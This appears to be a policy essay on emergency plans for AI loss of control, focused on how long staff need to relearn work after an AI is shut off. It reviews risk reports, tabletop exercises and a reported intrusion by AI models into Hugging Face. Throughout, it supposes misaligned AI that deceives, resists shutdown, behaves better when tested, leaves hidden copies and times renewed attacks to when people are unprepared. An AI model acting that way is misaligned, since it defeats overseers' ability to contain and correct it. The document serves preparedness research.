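Anthropic has become slightly more worried about misalignment. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because the hacking incidents had made it less certain. It kept that rating later that month in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company's assessments, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk was still low for the newer Mythos 5.2.

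Outside checks on this judgement are limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but say they relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more internal data for a separate review of the risks from automating AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that review, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

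OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor through its written reasoning. It also warns that a model that shows no failures in a test may still be unreliable elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that is present in all contexts from misalignment that appears only in some. Anthropic considers severe, undetected misalignment of the first kind very unlikely and expects little harm from the second, but accepts that the second may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. A tendency to act against people only when they were out of practice would be of the second kind, and testers could easily miss it if they never varied how competent the people were.

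## What emergency plans assume about time

Published emergency plans for loss of control of an AI deal mainly with noticing the problem and stopping the system. They cover only briefly how long people would need to do the AI's work themselves. Exercises based on such emergencies have covered days or weeks, but people may need months to relearn the skills.

### Warnings before an emergency

Loss of control usually means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven signs of trouble, such as deception and resistance to shutdown, and rates the danger from 0 to 5. At level 1 the signs appear only in research, at level 3 they form a pattern across real incidents,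 and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. Developers and governments should agree in advance how to respond at each level.

The levels have no times attached, although Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that a system may already be in wide use by level 4, and that an AI may act too fast for people to contain it. They also allow for an AI that reacts to people, for instance by behaving better when it detects a test. But all seven signs concern the AI, so a hospital with practised pharmacists would get the same warning as one with none, although the second is in far more danger. A separate scale for how well staff manage without the AI would show the difference.

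In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues expect an incident to be detected, then escalated, then contained. They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want AI developers to hold regular training exercises, but these would teach developers' staff to raise the alarm and would not prepare hospital staff to work without AI. In April 2025, China's President Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency response systems. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests meeting part of that need with tests before deployment and safety measures planned in advance, which also focus on the time before an emergency.

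In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, only 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They rate each scenario by its severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, which they call "persistence", in a different sense from Axelrod and Iliev's. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes as they fall, "but not standing the fallen ones back up", so the rating leaves out recovery, which includes relearning skills. They also use the same cost estimate for both ratings, so their graph cannot show a disaster that is quick to stop but slow to recover from.

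Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where developers and users deploy AI and what they permit it to do. They call for emergency plans that are easy to put into action, but do not set one out. They expect society to become so vulnerable that a single malfunction or misaligned system could cause a loss of control, and they compare each deployment from then on to a roll of the dice. That comparison suits accidents better than an opponent, which could wait until people are poorly prepared. However, they consider elsewhere an AI that quietly gathers resources before any harm occurs.

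### A plan that expects the opponent to return

The plan most relevant to the relearning window is *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University. It builds on the RAND and Apollo work and separates cases where regaining control is impossible from those where it is extremely costly. Only prevention helps with the impossible cases. In the costly ones, people contain the AI so that it cannot operate freely, then neutralise the threat, and then recover. Containment may mean isolating one data centre or, at the extreme, shutting down power grids.

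An accidental loss of control might come from AI systems that interact too fast for anyone to supervise. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading, because people can reset them quickly. In an adversarial case, the AI adapts and works against the response, so people should keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A contained AI might leave hidden copies that restart when news reports show that people are relaxing containment. Such an AI would time its return to a stage of the recovery, but it would be waiting for containment to end, not for a shortage of skill.

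Gruetzemacher treats lost skill as an accidental problem called "slow capture", in which people depend on AI for years and their competence fades. The framework therefore places the adaptive opponent and the unpractised staff in different branches. Gruetzemacher accepts that cases can overlap but does not work through one in which an AI exploits an accidental loss of skill.

The framework gives no recovery times, but notes that containment does more damage the longer neutralisation takes. This suggests another reason skill matters. Suppose neutralising an AI takes six months, but people can bear only two months without the systems they shut down. They will have to relax containment four months early and, by Gruetzemacher's account, will then face much the same threat as before. People who could do those systems' work by hand might be able to maintain containment for the full six months.

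### Exercises that end within weeks

RAND has also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises with 50 participants, 17 of them listed as current or former US government officials. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

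Players in all four runs wanted to know what similar attacks could follow in the coming days. Not knowing made them favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They also asked for a way to shut down selected systems, a detailed response plan, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care.

A backup helps only if somebody can run it, and the game ended too early for players to find out whether anyone could. RAND also wrote both turns in advance, so the AI could not respond to the players' decisions. A third turn set six months later could test the relearning window. One team would play the AI, see how far each hospital had got with retraining, and choose when to act.

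Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). The opponents were human criminals using a powerful AI model. Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A participant in an earlier simulation in Washington complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the situations (Institute for Security and Technology, *Responding to the Unknown*, 2025).

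A real incident in July 2026 was also short. OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the damage was limited and that Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and fixed the flaws. Nobody had to relearn a job, but Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI to detect the intruder, so an organisation that switched off all its AI might also lose its best way to notice a second attack.

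### Measures that could help

Five measures bear on the relearning window. Their likely effects, mostly inferred from the evidence in earlier sections, are as follows.

| Measure | Residual competence | Length of the window | Repeated strikes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep some people in practice | Raises it | Shortens it, especially if they can teach | Helps people cope with them | Some of the AI's benefits |
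| Hold regular drills without AI | Raises it a little | Shortens it by revealing forgotten steps | Little effect | Staff time and disruption |
| Keep teachers and manuals in reserve | Preserves it in a few people | Shortens it | Limits the damage if the AI cannot reach them | Salaries and updates |
| Restore urgent work first | No effect | Shortens it for urgent work | Leaves fewer vital targets | Other work waits |
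| Isolate the suspect system first | No effect | May lengthen it | Limits them most | Everything the system still did |

The evidence for regular practice comes mainly from modelling, though aviation already uses such practice. Park and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends more manual flying during quiet parts of a flight. In their simulation, even one day in five without AI left people's capability low.

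*The Institutional Window* (2026) implies that people may need far more practice than that. In its model, people learn mainly by dealing with cases the AI gets wrong. Their skill stays constant if the share of cases they work themselves is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If people learn from the AI's failures ten times as fast as they forget, they must work half of all cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. An AI that fails less often therefore requires more manual work. The paper puts the share for radiologists at more than nine in ten.

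A department that followed this advice for everyone would barely use its AI. The result also depends on the assumption that people learn less from checking a correct answer than from diagnosing a failure. Practising on a collection of past failures might therefore maintain the same skill with far fewer cases. Alternatively, a few people could work almost entirely without AI, so that they can teach the rest if necessary. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that institutions should require practice rather than rely on individuals' good intentions. That seems right, since people with a full workload have good reason to put practice off.

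Shelby calls a manual fallback "fictional" if the organisation has let the old process decay. A fallback counts only if the organisation staffs it, keeps those staff competent and practises it often. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends tracking how well people perform unaided over months of AI use. None of these works measures how much a drill shortens recovery. Drills need to cover outages longer than the few hours Ascension's staff had trained for.

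Routine drills may have another advantage against a misaligned AI. Unlike sudden retraining, a drill that people have held every month for years does not warn the AI that they are about to remove it.

**Teachers and manuals.** Organisations often assume that human ability will return once they remove an AI. Frimpong argues that they may instead be short of skilled staff, tacit knowledge (unwritten know-how) and confidence in their own judgement. Manuals alone cannot supply any of these, so teachers are the more valuable reserve. The Finnish accountants' courses and consultants support this, as does the decline of German pilot training after flying schools gave up their instructors. Printed manuals are still worth keeping because they are cheap and an AI cannot edit them.

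Gruetzemacher would restore governance, digital infrastructure, finance and supply chains first. RAND's players had no such list, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. Setting an order gets the most urgent work staffed sooner. In an invented example, five tasks each need three months of the same teachers' time. If the teachers divide their time equally, staff are ready for all five tasks in month 15. If they teach one task at a time, staff are ready for the first in month 3, for another every three months after that, and for the last still in month 15. But an opponent who knows the order also knows which work will stay weak the longest.

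Isolating the suspect system does most to prevent further strikes, provided that no copies remain elsewhere. But it may slow relearning unless staff still have trustworthy records to check their work against. It also starts the relearning window immediately, whether or not anyone is ready. Managers who know that their staff cannot cope without the system may delay isolating it, so the other measures also make timely isolation more likely.

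### Whether a plan for accidents is enough

People who practice without AI give up real benefits. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a firm that accepts lower output now to build the skill it will need when its AI fails. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI fails and how much harm the failures cause.

Suppose AI lets a hospital do 25% more work. If staff practice working without it one day in five, output falls by 4%, which adds up to 0.4 years' output over a decade. Suppose also that the hospital loses its AI once in that decade and works at half capacity for a year. If practice shortened that year by a quarter, it would save 0.125 years' output, less than a third of the output lost to practice. Practice would be worthwhile only if losing work in the crisis did more than about three times as much harm as losing the same amount in normal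 times. That is plausible for an emergency department but not for a billing office. Having one employee in twenty always work without AI would reduce output by only 1%, and would make up for that loss if it shortened the crisis by about ten weeks.

Although these numbers are invented, they are a reason not to make everyone practise everything. They also do not depend on the AI being hostile. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life because people are adding unpredictable systems to already complex infrastructure. Jackson argues that firms and countries that manage these accidents well could overtake rivals that adopted advanced AI first. If so, ordinary failures may justify most of the preparation, even for someone who thinks a hostile AI very unlikely. Most of the extra precautions against a hostile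 AI, such as keeping retraining records where it cannot read them, cost little.

A plan written for accidents may prepare for too short an outage, because it can assume that engineers will repair the AI and switch it back on, as with Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers. A hospital that expects its AI back within days can manage with paper forms and overtime, without retraining staff. But if managers suspect that the AI has been steering results, they may have to keep it off for months, even if the suspicion later proves wrong. The need to prepare for a long outage therefore depends on how often people will stop trusting an AI they rely on, which could be much more often than an AI actually turns against them.
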